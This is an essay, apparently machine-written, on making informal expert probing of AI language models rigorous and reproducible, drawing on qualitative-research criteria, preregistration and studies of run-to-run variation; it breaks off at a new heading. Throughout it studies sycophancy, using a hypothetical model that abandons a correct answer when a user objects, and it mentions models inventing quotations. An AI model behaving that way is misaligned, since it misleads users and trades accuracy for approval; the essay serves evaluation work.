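# Making expert hands-on probing of frontier AI models rigorous and reproducible

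## What expert probing is and how it is done

Expert probing is open-ended, hands-on testing of an AI model by someone with relevant experience, who chooses the questions and changes them based on the answers. The models are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and commands to other software in response to written instructions. People at the companies that build these models, and people who review them in public, call a quick round of probing a "vibe check". A probe is any question, task or conversation a tester uses to learn how a model behaves. A finding is a claim about the model that the tester draws from one or more probes, such as "it ignores word limits".

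Expert probing is related to two other kinds of test, benchmarks and structured red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run in the same way on every model. Structured red-teaming is an organised search for harmful or unwanted behaviour, with assigned targets, instructions and rules for judging results. An expert prober works without most of this structure, and can drop a line of questioning after one dull answer or spend an hour following up a strange answer.

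In a hypothetical example, a tester opens the developer's chat application on the day a new model comes out and asks whether 1900 was a leap year. The model correctly answers that it was not, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The tester replies that this is wrong and that 1900 was a leap year, but gives no reason. The model apologises and agrees. The tester writes in a notebook, "caves when you push back". Researchers call the suspected trait sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. One exchange may not be enough to show that the model has this trait.

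### Who probes, and when

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the plainest description of expert probing inside a laboratory. Before a launch, experienced designers of model behaviour at the company spend a good deal of time talking to the new model. They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should act, and they ask whether the answers feel helpful and respectful and fit the Spec. OpenAI concedes that this involves "judgment and taste". These sessions, known as vibe checks, run alongside automated tests on fixed datasets, safety evaluations (including red-teaming) and A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company looks at their ratings and usage. The vibe checks are meant to catch what the automated tests and A/B tests miss. OpenAI does not say how many people take part, how long they spend or which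 probes they use. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (Jessica, 2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also notes that the company's account of its evaluations gives little concrete detail. Anthropic has since included an "Impressions" section for observations of this kind in the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, abilities and risks.

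Developers also give selected outsiders early access to their models. In a typical example, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the group behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. He calls it "the best model we've ever tested" and praises how efficiently it learns unfamiliar environments. Kamradt is well placed to judge, but readers of such a quote see the conclusion without the probes behind it, and the developer chose the quote. His assessment may also rest as much on benchmark runs as on hands-on use.

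Independent reviewers usually explain more of how they reached their conclusions. In September 2026 Every, a media and software company, published a review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 after using the model for about a week before launch. Five named staff members gave verdicts on a scale from a gold medal down to "trash release". The review combines pure impressions, such as the chief executive's first message to colleagues that he could actually understand what the model was saying, with findings a reader could check. The model wrote 1,288 words when asked for a hotel recommendation of at most 1,000. It supplied 43 supporting quotations when asked for eight to twelve, and five of the 27 that the reviewers could check were not in the source. One tester asked the model to rebuild the company's document editor from scratch with a single prompt, the same job he had given its predecessor in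 June. Anthropic supplied the early access and, according to Every, had no say in the review. By November Every's series of these reviews included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

A single reviewer can also probe a model on a much smaller scale. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Simon Willison (2026) describes getting access to GPT-6 Astra one afternoon and asking it to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. He ran the request at five settings for how long the model reasons before answering, put the results in a grid beside those of three older models, and linked to a full transcript of the inputs and outputs. This is close to a benchmark with one item, but it is still probing because Willison judges the drawings by looking at them, without a scoring rule.

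The answer probably matters most to people who have to choose a model for a product, as Every also had to. Marcus Moretti, who works on its Slack assistant, compared Fable 5.1 with the older Opus 5 inside that assistant, using instructions that he and his colleagues had tuned for Opus 5. He judged that Fable 5.1 produced comparable output with less than half the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that developers are charged for), but warned that it could do worse on jobs needing many tools. For the company's editing software, a colleague had Fable 5.1 edit 20 old drafts that the editor in chief had already edited. It found her edits about as often as Opus 5 did, in less than half the time, but then discarded about half of what it had found. The colleague concluded that Opus 5 should stay. The chief executive concluded from the same test that the new model was a little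 worse and a lot faster. They agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about what an editing tool needs, which a longer test would not have settled.

Expert probing is a job in itself at some companies. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* profiles Nate Schmidt, an engineer at the coding-tool company Cursor who studies how models succeed and fail and what makes a developer abandon one halfway through a task. A companion piece, also titled *Working at the frontier* (2026), describes Silas Alberti, the head of research at Cognition, trying nearly every Claude model inside that company's software agent. Both pieces are advertisements by Anthropic, whose model comes out well in them, so they are decent evidence that the role exists but don't reliably show how well anyone performs it.

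Ethan Mollick recommends the practice to organisations in general in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*. He keeps dozens of personal test prompts, including an otter on a plane for image models and a starship control panel for models that write code. He thinks an experienced user can learn something from them about a model's errors, recurring themes and sameness. He calls the method "very idiosyncratic" but thinks it can be enough for one person choosing a tool. He thinks a company whose model will advise hundreds of employees should go further and give it realistic tasks, run each several times and have experts assess the results.

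### What testers vary

Those are individual, fairly visible cases. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, April 2026) gives a wider view by combining a survey of users with an analysis of public model comparisons. It uses the term "vibe-testing", which the survey explained as informally evaluating a model through direct interaction, with one's own prompts or tasks. The term covers ordinary users as well as experts.

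Of the 51 volunteers who answered the survey, 82% had vibe-tested a model. Among those who answered a further question, 86% (38 of 44 people, calculated from the percentages) had found at least once that a model felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. The question covered only whether this had ever happened, not how often. Asked to rate how closely their impressions match published results on a scale from 1 to 7, half chose 5 or 6, fewer than a quarter chose a score below the midpoint, and nobody chose 1 or 7. These users seem to find that benchmarks match their experience fairly well, with some memorable exceptions.

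Nearly three quarters of respondents try tasks from their own work, and about two thirds compare models side by side. Some 45% give vague instructions on purpose to see what the model does with them. Only 39% typically run the same prompt again. About half improvise their prompts each time, and one in ten has a consistent set. When judging answers, 92% named correctness among the things that matter most, well ahead of clarity (59%) and fit with their own way of working (41%). "Vibe" is therefore a slightly misleading word for this practice, since most respondents are checking whether answers are correct on tasks where they can judge that.

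For the second half of the study Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparison reports: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and contain a qualitative judgement. Two language models picked out the passages in which someone judged a model on a specific task, and the researchers checked these by hand and merged the criteria they found into a common list. (In a footnote they say that they chose the two models by vibe-testing.)

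The resulting account has two parts, since a tester adapts both the prompt and the standard of judgement. On the prompt side there are seven things to vary:

- the type of task
- its complexity
- whether it comes with a real-world setting
- the role or audience it assumes
- how much it leaves unsaid
- how tightly it constrains the answer
- whether it supplies reference material

The leap-year question is simple and factual, with no setting, stated audience or attached source. If the tester had claimed to be a historian of calendars or pasted in a page from an almanac, that would have been a different probe, and the model might well have kept its original answer.

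The judgement side of the list has eleven entries. One is the comparison set-up: whether the tester reads two models side by side, reruns a prompt or tries several. The others are qualities of the response, namely correctness, clarity, the mental effort it demands, tone, fit with the user's work, friction, handling of ambiguity, stability across reruns, trustworthiness, and how human it seems. Friction covers a model that resists what the user wants, and a typical complaint is "It kept insisting". In the invented example, a model that politely repeated that 1900 was not a leap year would score well on correctness, but a user who was sure of the opposite might mark it down for friction. Two testers could therefore faithfully report opposite findings about the same behaviour.

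Itzhak and colleagues also tested whether both parts affect the verdict. They described four imaginary programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had language models rewrite standard coding problems as each programmer might pose them, then judge the answers from that programmer's point of view. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did both the rewriting and the judging, and was also one of the models being compared. With the beginner as judge and the original problem wording, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons. With the problems reworded for the beginner, it won 77%. Neutral paraphrases left the figure at 6%, so rewording alone did not cause the increase. It is unclear how far to trust this large difference, because human judges agreed poorly with one another and with the machine judges on the rewritten prompts. The researchers themselves treat that part of the validation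 as inconclusive.

Neither sample can show how common any practice or opinion is. The survey recruited respondents through social media posts aimed at a technical audience. Forty-seven per cent called themselves AI experts, another 47% had technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI tools every day. People who never test models had little reason to reply. The researchers chose the 40 reports for concreteness and variety, and found them partly by searching for words such as "feels" and "vibes", which helps explain why the reports are full of subjective criteria. The list of dimensions is a useful vocabulary for describing what a tester did, but it may be incomplete, because laboratory staff testing models before release may do things that do not appear in public reports.

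### Where informal checks lead

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on top of language models, between February and May 2025. Their work included clinical documentation, legal research and voice interfaces for cars. Twelve described starting with informal "vibe checks", which one called "irreplaceable", but only three could explain with any clarity what they did during one.

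Those who could explain their approach had often built a structured process around their first impressions. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud to hear whether a real person might say them, and scored them out of ten in what the designer called "a gigantic spreadsheet". The scores were still based on vibes, the designer said, but the process for reaching them was structured. A data scientist working on tools for law enforcement used the first session to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch of answers with different models, prompts and settings, and gave users a spreadsheet of them to rate. Someone working on an educational product kept a list of what made them like or dislike an output, and turned it into written criteria.

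In each of these cases, the criteria developed from an initial impression. Fourteen of the nineteen described extracting criteria from qualitative material in a similar way, and eleven had tried to turn their habits into a reusable procedure, though most said they had not yet succeeded.

Seventeen of the nineteen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, the difficulty that gives the study its title. One team learned from a tester that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted this but could not tell from the remark whether to change the instructions, the length of the replies or the whole flow of the conversation. Scores raised the same problem. A designer of municipal services pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to act on if nobody knows what caused it. These people were testing complete products, which combine a model with instructions, document search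 and an interface, and any of those can be at fault. A tester who uses a model inside an application is likewise testing the whole application, so what they find may not be caused by the model.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal "vibe checks" are a necessary adaptation to how language models behave, and that researchers should support and systematise them instead of waiting for better metrics to replace them. The interviews show that practitioners rely on these checks and value them, but not that the checks are accurate, because the study recorded what people said they did and had no way to compare a check with how the product later performed. The researchers acknowledge the reliance on self-report and note that recruiting through professional networks may have favoured people already interested in evaluation.

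### Runs, system prompts and what makes a finding good

A run is one execution of a probe from a fresh start. The same probe can give different answers on different runs because the software draws each token at random, according to probabilities the language model computes for every possible next token. The model computes these probabilities from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so an early draw can change the rest of the answer.

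A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that after the tester's objection, the model gives 70% to a word that opens a defence of its answer and 30% to a word that opens an apology. At temperature 1, about three runs in ten begin with the apology, and the model is likely to continue an apology once it has started one. The apology's share falls to about 16% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 40% at temperature 2. The tester in the example saw one apology, which a model that always gives way would produce, but a model that usually stands firm would also produce one fairly often.

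How much runs differ depends on the model and the question. Mollick asked several models, ten times each, to rate a business plan for delivering guacamole by drone from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent across runs, but ratings differed widely between models. A tester cannot know in advance how much the answers to a given probe will vary from run to run.

The second thing that shapes an answer is the system prompt, text that the developer or the maker of an application places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. It can give the model a role, a tone and a set of rules. Its effect can be large. When a GPT-4o update of April 2025 proved too flattering, OpenAI first edited the system prompt and then restored the older model. In the leap-year case, the chat application's system prompt might ask the model to be accommodating, and a tester who reached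 the same model by another route might never see the apology. Other software around the model also affects results. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI 3 benchmark with OpenAI's own connecting software, which carries the model's earlier reasoning over from one request to the next, and 62.7% with the benchmark's default set-up.

One doubt about the finding "caves when you push back" is its reliability, meaning how far repeated runs, testers or raters (the people or models that judge transcripts) give the same result. If the tester starts the leap-year conversation afresh ten times and the model gives way in four of them, a single run is an unreliable guide to what it will do. Results can vary as much between testers as between runs. In Every's *Vibe Check* of the earlier Claude Fable 5, seven staff members used the model for about a week. Those most skilled with AI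 found it a paradigm shift for their hardest tasks, while the less skilled struggled to find a use for it.

Validity is how far a result shows what people take it to show. Van der Maden and colleagues separate the construct, which is the quality an evaluator cares about, from the measurement used to represent it. "Helpfulness" might be measured by a completion rate, a satisfaction score or a quality rating, and each captures a different part of it. In the example, the construct is sycophancy and the measurement is whether the model keeps a correct answer after an objection. If the model drops its answer in ten runs out of ten, the result is reliable but could still mislead. The model may drop its answer after any follow-up, including a neutral request to check the arithmetic. That would be a fault, but it would have little to do with pleasing the user.

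A test is reproducible if someone else can follow the record, repeat the test and get the same result. Individual runs can differ. "The model gave in four times out of ten" is a reproducible finding if a colleague who follows the same steps gets a similar split. To follow them, the colleague needs the exact wording of the question and the objection, the model version, the settings and, where the tester can get it, the system prompt. The tester in the example has only a line in a notebook. If a colleague tried the same thing the next morning and the model did not give in, the colleague could not tell whether the first tester had been wrong, had been lucky or had asked in a different way.

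## What qualitative research requires of such work

Researchers who study people through interviews and observation have long faced the same problem as people who probe AI models by hand. Their evidence is mostly words, they choose each question based on the last answer, and critics have called their results subjective and hard to repeat. In response, Guba (1981), in *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, proposed four criteria for judging whether such research is trustworthy. He developed his ideas with Yvonna Lincoln, and later writers often cite their 1985 book, *Naturalistic Inquiry*. According to Shenton (2004), in *Strategies for ensuring trustworthiness in qualitative research projects*, many researchers have accepted these criteria.

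### Guba's four criteria

Guba began with four questions a reader might ask about any study: whether the finding is true of the people studied, whether it holds elsewhere, whether a repeat would give the same result, and whether it reflects those people or the researcher's biases. Experimenters have a standard term for each concern. Guba proposed a counterpart to each, along with the minimum a researcher should do to meet it.

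| Criterion | Experimenters' term | Guba's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Internal validity | Triangulation and member checks |
| Transferability | External validity | Thick description |
| Dependability | Reliability | An audit trail |
| Confirmability | Objectivity | Triangulation and reflexivity |

He thought these methods could persuade readers that a study is trustworthy but could not compel them to agree. He gave no rule for how much triangulation is enough and expected researchers to learn this by trying. The criteria also depend on one another. According to teaching material from the University of Connecticut, a study cannot be transferable unless it is credible, or credible unless it is dependable.

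Credibility is confidence that a finding is right about what the researcher studied. One way to earn it is prolonged engagement, which means staying long enough to test first impressions. If a researcher's journal still describes the local people in the same terms after six months, Guba suspects that they have learned nothing from being there. Another way is triangulation, which means checking a finding against different sources, methods, investigators or theories. Guba would accept no information without at least two sources. Researchers should also account for negative cases, which are instances that do not fit their interpretation.

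The leap-year tester would therefore object to other correct answers, such as the boiling point of water or the output of a short program, and ask a colleague to try the same thing. The tester would also look for conversations in which the model keeps its answer. If it changes its answer about the leap year and an obscure treaty date but not about 7 × 8 = 56, "caves when you push back" is too broad, and "gives way on facts that people often get wrong" might be closer. Every's reviews partly meet this standard, since several people try the model on different jobs. Public probing overall looks weaker on negative cases. Most of the people Itzhak and colleagues surveyed do not usually rerun a prompt, although that is the easiest way to find a result that does not fit.

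Transferability is the extent to which a finding carries over to another setting. Guba leaves that judgement largely to the reader, while the researcher supplies a thick description, with enough detail about the setting for readers to compare it with their own. A tester would report the application, the date, the model version, the wording of the prompt and the earlier conversation. Guba also recommends purposive sampling, choosing cases for their range instead of their typicality. An interviewer might ask each person to suggest someone whose views differ as much as possible from their own. A tester could likewise make each probe as unlike the last as possible, moving from a calendar question to a tax question to a user who claims to be a professor.

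Public probing varies in how well it lets readers judge whether their own case is similar. Moretti's comparison inside Every's Slack assistant gives them a good idea, but praise on a developer's launch page, with no probes attached, gives them nothing to compare with their own case.

Dependability, Guba's version of reliability, allows for change that the researcher can trace, which he called "trackable variance". Results may shift because of error, because the thing under study has changed, or because the researcher has become better at studying it. All three can happen in an afternoon of probing. Random token sampling may produce a different answer, the developer may edit the system prompt, or the tester may learn to word the objection more forcefully.

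To separate these causes, a researcher keeps an audit trail, a record complete enough for an outsider to follow how the researcher got from raw material to conclusions. Guba took the idea from financial auditing, in which an accountant checks that a company keeps its books by an accepted method and that the entries support the final figure. His trail consists of the raw notes and a running journal of what the researcher did. The line in the tester's notebook is not an audit trail. Willison's pelican comparison comes much closer because it links to every input and output. A full trail would also explain choices, such as why a tester dropped one line of questioning and pursued another.

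As a further check, Guba suggests splitting a research team into halves that work separately and compare notes, perhaps daily. Researchers disagree about whether the halves should reach the same interpretation. Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025), in *DeTAILS*, note that reflexive thematic analysis, an influential method for finding themes in text, does not aim for agreement between coders.

The remaining criterion, confirmability, requires that an outsider be able to trace each interpretation back to data that support it. A tester who writes that a model "caves" has to cite a transcript in which it gives up a correct answer. Confirmability also calls for reflexivity, the researcher's account of their own influence on the work. Guba wanted researchers to keep a daily journal for this, including changes of mind. The tester might record that they had read complaints about flattery in the previous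 model that morning, and that they picked the leap-year question hoping the new model would fail. Every's disclosure of its dealings with Anthropic covered the conflicts of interest a newspaper would cover, but reflexivity also requires the reviewers to say what they expected to find.

Ordinary public probing is therefore strongest in the variety of people and tasks it includes, and weakest in keeping records and stating expectations. This is fairly encouraging, because saving a transcript and writing down a hunch is much easier than recruiting more experts.

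### Tracy's alternative

The communication scholar Sarah Tracy proposed a broader set of standards in 2010. Tracy and Hinrichs (2017), in *Big Tent Criteria for Qualitative Quality*, list eight: a worthy topic, rich rigour, sincerity, credibility, resonance, significant contribution, ethics and meaningful coherence. Tracy and Hinrichs treat these as goals and let researchers choose how to meet them, so a study can be credible without using every method on Guba's list.

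Some of Tracy and Hinrichs's criteria fit probing better than Guba's scheme does. Sincerity includes admitting mistakes, surprises and changes of direction, and a tester who adapts every question has many of these to report. For rich rigour, Tracy and Hinrichs set no minimum time or quantity of data. A researcher needs enough to support the claim, and a method at least as complex as the thing under study. One leap-year exchange is enough to show that the model gave in once, but far too little to support a claim about its character.

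Other parts suit this work less well. A report has resonance if it affects readers and lets them connect the findings with their own lives, and a vivid anecdote about a sycophantic chatbot could do both while misrepresenting the model. Tracy and Hinrichs also call reliability and replicability "unsuitable yardsticks" for qualitative research. That position is reasonable for a study of how executives think about family life, but it is hard to defend for the claim that a model abandons correct answers, because anyone with access to the model can try to repeat the finding.

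### Where a model differs from an interviewee

Guba would have resisted that last point if the subject were a person. He thought it inappropriate to fault a naturalistic study, his term for research of this kind, for lacking controls or replication. He argued that people and their circumstances form a whole, and that isolating one factor distorts it. The researcher and the person also change each other, so a second interview cannot repeat the first.

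Much of this does not apply to a language model. With any memory feature switched off, a new run retains nothing from the last one. A tester who uses the developer's programming interface can copy the conversation up to the model's correct answer and then continue it in different ways, with "That is wrong" in one copy and "Could you check that?" in another. Everything before the last message is identical, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from the change of wording. An interviewer cannot do this with a person. Guba also told researchers to choose the approach whose assumptions best fit what they are studying. By that standard, testers who apply his criteria to a model should still use replication and controls wherever possible, even though he exempted researchers who study people.

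A thousand runs of the leap-year probe would establish quite precisely how often the model gives way on that question in that wording, but they would show little about whether it gives way on a drug dose halfway through a long conversation. Guba's concern with context still applies when extending the result to other situations, and so does his advice to seek variety.

Member checks cause the opposite difficulty. In a member check, the researcher takes a finding back to the people it describes and asks whether they recognise it. Guba considered this the most important thing a researcher can do for credibility. A tester could ask the model whether it changed its answer to please the user, but the reply would be one more output shaped by how the tester put the question. A model that tends to agree with users might well agree with this too, so the check is least useful for the trait the tester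 suspects. Tracy and Hinrichs prefer "member reflections", which can be informative whether or not participants agree with the researcher. A tester can likewise treat the model's explanation of itself as more behaviour to study.

Researchers can also compare what people tell them with how those people behave. In Guba's example, videotapes of real classrooms can test a study's claim about how teachers behave. A model has no behavior outside its conversations, so the closest equivalent is its conversations with other users. The developer may have records of those, but an outside tester does not. In the running example, the tester can use the calendar to check whether 1900 was a leap year, but there is no such outside fact for a finding like "it feels warmer than the last version".

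In fieldwork, prolonged engagement gives local people time to get used to the researcher and gives the researcher time to outgrow first impressions. Only the second purpose applies fully to testing models. A model does not get used to a tester from one fresh run to the next, and within a single long conversation the accumulating text changes its answers.

Finally, the developer may replace the model being studied. Guba quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach's remark that generalisations decay like radioactive substances until they are "more history than science". With models the change is more sudden. A version that the developer leaves unchanged is more stable than any person, so a tester can make firm claims about it. Once the developer replaces it, nobody knows which of those claims still hold. Every moved on from Fable 5.1 to its successor in about two months, and the long fieldwork Guba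 had in mind would take several times as long.

### Exploratory and confirmatory testing

Exploratory testing looks for something worth claiming, and confirmatory testing uses fresh runs to check a claim already written down. *Preregistering qualitative research* (Haven and Van Grootel, 2019) draws this distinction in terms of prediction, where the researcher states a hypothesis before making the observation that could contradict it, and postdiction, where the hypothesis comes after the observation. Haven and Van Grootel see nothing wrong with postdiction, which is how most qualitative research proceeds, but it does damage when a researcher presents it as prediction.

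Suppose a model gives way to unexplained objections in 10% of runs, whatever the question. A tester who tries 20 different questions once each has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of seeing it give way at least once. If it gives way on the leap-year question, the tester may conclude that the model has a particular weakness about calendars. In ten new runs of the same probe, the model would give way once on average, which would make the calendar theory much less plausible. The original run cannot test the theory, because the tester came up with the theory after seeing that run.

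In preregistration, the researcher writes down the question and the plan before collecting data and deposits a dated copy in a public registry as proof that they came first. The leap-year tester might predict that when the model answers a factual question correctly, replying "That is wrong" will make it drop the answer in at least 30% of runs, and more often than asking it to check will. The plan would name the model version and settings, list ten new questions with ten runs each, and define what counts as dropping an answer. Without that definition, the tester could wait until after seeing a reply such as "You may be right, but I still think it was not a leap year" to decide whether it counts.

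Preregistration came from quantitative research, and Haven and Van Grootel answer several objections to using it in qualitative work. Qualitative studies mostly generate theories instead of testing them, but Haven and Van Grootel argue that a study without a hypothesis still has aims, methods and reasons, and that readers benefit from seeing those in advance. Because designs have to change during the work, they propose making the registration a "living document", which the researcher can freeze again at each stage so that readers can follow the changes. They think subjectivity makes registration more useful, because researchers have to state their assumptions before the data can influence them. Unlike an outside audit, which can be slow and costly, registration is free and anyone can inspect it.

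In *Preregistering Qualitative Research* (2020), Haven, Errington and colleagues asked qualitative researchers what a registration form should contain. Of the 295 people they invited, 48 took part over two rounds of questionnaires, including 19 from the team's own networks. The resulting form has 13 items. Hypotheses are optional and have no separate item, because the panel thought them relevant to only some qualitative studies. The form includes an item on when the researcher will stop collecting data, which testers would do well to answer, because someone who keeps objecting until the model gives in, and then stops, will always have a finding. With a response rate of 16%, the study cannot establish how widely qualitative researchers want such a form, and Haven and colleagues do not claim that it does.

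*Preregistration in Qualitative Research* compared 214 published studies with the plans their researchers had registered between 2020 and 2023, and found at least one change in 99% of them. About 40% of the changes were rewordings without much substance, 26% were adaptations to events in the field and 19% altered the focus of the research. Registration evidently did not stop these researchers from changing course. But they gave an explicit justification in only 18.6% of cases, so readers could often see that a plan had changed without learning why. The comparison also leaves out anyone who was deterred by the prospect of registering.

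It is also unclear whether preregistration keeps researchers honest with themselves. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed in retrospect. The answers had practically no correlation with whether they had preregistered (r = −0.01). The study relied on self-reports, so it does not rule out an effect, but it weakens the claim that writing down a prediction protects against the feeling of having known the result all along. The benefit to readers is more certain, because they can check when the claim was written down.

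### Whether rules would destroy what makes probing useful

There is a good case against applying these requirements to model testing. A team may have only a day to decide whether to switch to a new model, and an hour spent planning leaves less time to discover problems such as invented quotations. A plan can also list only what its author can already put into words. Guba, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, distinguishes knowledge that people can state from tacit knowledge, the intuitions and feelings that they cannot. An experienced tester may sense that a model's apology is a little too quick long before being able to define "too quick", and a procedure that allows only defined criteria would exclude that observation.

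Written rules may not even describe what experts do. Guba borrows the philosopher Abraham Kaplan's term "reconstructed logic" for the account researchers give afterwards of how they worked, which often doesn't match what they did. Few of the product builders whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed could explain clearly what their vibe checks involved. Rules based on such explanations might standardise what practitioners say they do while missing the skill they use.

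Many qualitative researchers share this worry. A group at the University of Oslo warns against turning open science into a checklist for every kind of research. Heidi Levitt, whom Rubin quotes, argues that being able to register a qualitative study does not make registration valuable to the people doing the study. Leach and Tracy, looking back at Tracy's eight criteria, stress that play is important for producing excellent research. Guba asked readers not to turn his criteria into an orthodoxy.

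The usual reply is that the rules only need to apply to the confirmatory step. Testers can explore freely, following hunches and dropping dull questions, and they have to meet the requirements only when they want others to believe a general claim. Guba's own advice is consistent with this. He thought good researchers put their tacit knowledge into words as quickly as they can, and specify what they can in advance while staying ready to change it.

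The leap-year finding would need only a one-paragraph plan and a hundred short runs, which a simple script can carry out in minutes. Showing the plan to someone else may be worth the delay. *A primer for choosing, designing and evaluating registered reports for qualitative methods* describes a format in which reviewers comment on a study's plan before the researchers collect their data. It reports that reviewers led its authors to replace some unnecessary interviews with more focused member checks, an improvement they had missed under time pressure. A colleague who read the leap-year plan would probably ask what happens when the user merely requests a second look.

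This reply seems right but incomplete. Separating exploration from confirmation is the most workable arrangement on offer, but it sets no requirements for exploration, which determines which claims get tested. If the tester never thinks to object to a correct answer, no confirmatory run will show how the model handles that objection. Rules for confirmation also cannot help a reader judge how much weight to give a review that found nothing wrong. The reader needs to know where the tester looked, so the explorer must still keep some of the records that the separation was supposed to make unnecessary.

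Some expert judgements also change meaning when turned into tests. The judgement that a model "drops a correct answer after an objection" changes little, but a tester who checks "the prose feels lifeless" by counting repeated phrases is testing a different claim. A panel of readers could judge the prose directly, without knowing which model wrote it, but the result would depend on how well those readers agree.

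Another difficulty is that people share early impressions on launch day, and others choose models based on them before anyone has confirmed them. Labelling such findings as exploratory would help careful readers, but a claim like "caves when you push back" is easier to repeat than the caveat attached to it.

Preregistration offers weaker protection here than in research on people. Interviews take weeks to arrange, so a plan dated before the fieldwork is good evidence that the researcher had not yet seen the results. A tester can run the leap-year test, reword it until it succeeds and register the successful version, all in one day. The registration date would be accurate, but the prediction would be worthless because the tester already knew the result. One remedy is for a colleague to write the ten new questions after the tester has registered the claim, and to run them before the tester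 sees them.

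## Running a probe again: samples, prompts and model versions

Suppose a colleague repeats the leap-year probe a week later and this time the model keeps its answer. The difference could be due to chance, a small change of wording, earlier conversation, a hidden system prompt or memory, a tool or setting, or a new version of the model. Some of these causes have much larger effects than others, and some are much easier for a tester to control.

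### Random sampling

How much identical runs disagree depends heavily on the model. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions on behalf of each of 340 real respondents, ten times with the same prompt. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. A tester used to the first two models might stop repeating probes and then draw wrong conclusions from a single run of GPT-5.4-mini.

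Benchmark scores vary much less. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), scores varied by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points over five runs of the whole question set, and the ranking of models did not change. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs per benchmark, in which almost 90% of results varied by less than a point. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Averaging over more questions makes a score more stable. If a model had an even chance of getting each question right, its score would have a standard deviation of 5 points on 100 questions and 1.6 points on 1,000, but its answer to any single question would still be as likely to be wrong as right. A steady benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a single probe will give the same result twice.

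Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software always pick the most probable token, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

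The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order of the additions. Other people's traffic can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the code so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in software for running models on one's own machines, which slows them by about 34% on average. The software also lets the user fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, so that runs at higher temperatures can be repeated too.

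The variation left at temperature 0 can be small or large. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared two such runs on reworded maths questions and found that between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o 100 times each at temperature 0. The model answered correctly in most runs for about 47% of the questions, but in all 100 runs for only about 30%.

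Temperature 0 can also hide the behaviour a tester is looking for. In the earlier example, the word that opens an apology had a 30% chance at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the model would almost always open with a defence. Someone who wants to know what users will experience should leave the temperature unchanged and repeat the probe.

### Small changes of wording

Meincke and colleagues also compared opening each question with "Please answer" and with "I order you to answer". The choice made no significant difference to GPT-4o's overall results, but on single questions it changed the share of correct answers by as much as 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. These are the most extreme results from 198 questions, but with 100 runs per wording, the gaps are too big to be due to chance. GPT-4o is an old model that doesn't reason before answering, so current models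 may well react less.

More recent evidence is mixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in their original wording and in five paraphrases. In 15% to 30% of cases, a model chose at least two different answers. But *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models when a language model reworded 262 prompts, many of them about what to deal with first. The two results are compatible, because rewording can change individual answers in opposite directions without changing the average. The result of a single probe can therefore still depend on its wording.

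If a tester pastes in exactly the same text each time, the result is repeatable but applies only to that wording. To claim that the model gives way to unexplained objections in general, the tester should write several in advance, such as "That is wrong", "No, it was a leap year" and "I'm sure you've got that backwards". The tester should run each one several times, because with one run apiece a chance difference will look like an effect of wording. The report should include every objection tested, even those that had no effect.

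### The path of a long conversation

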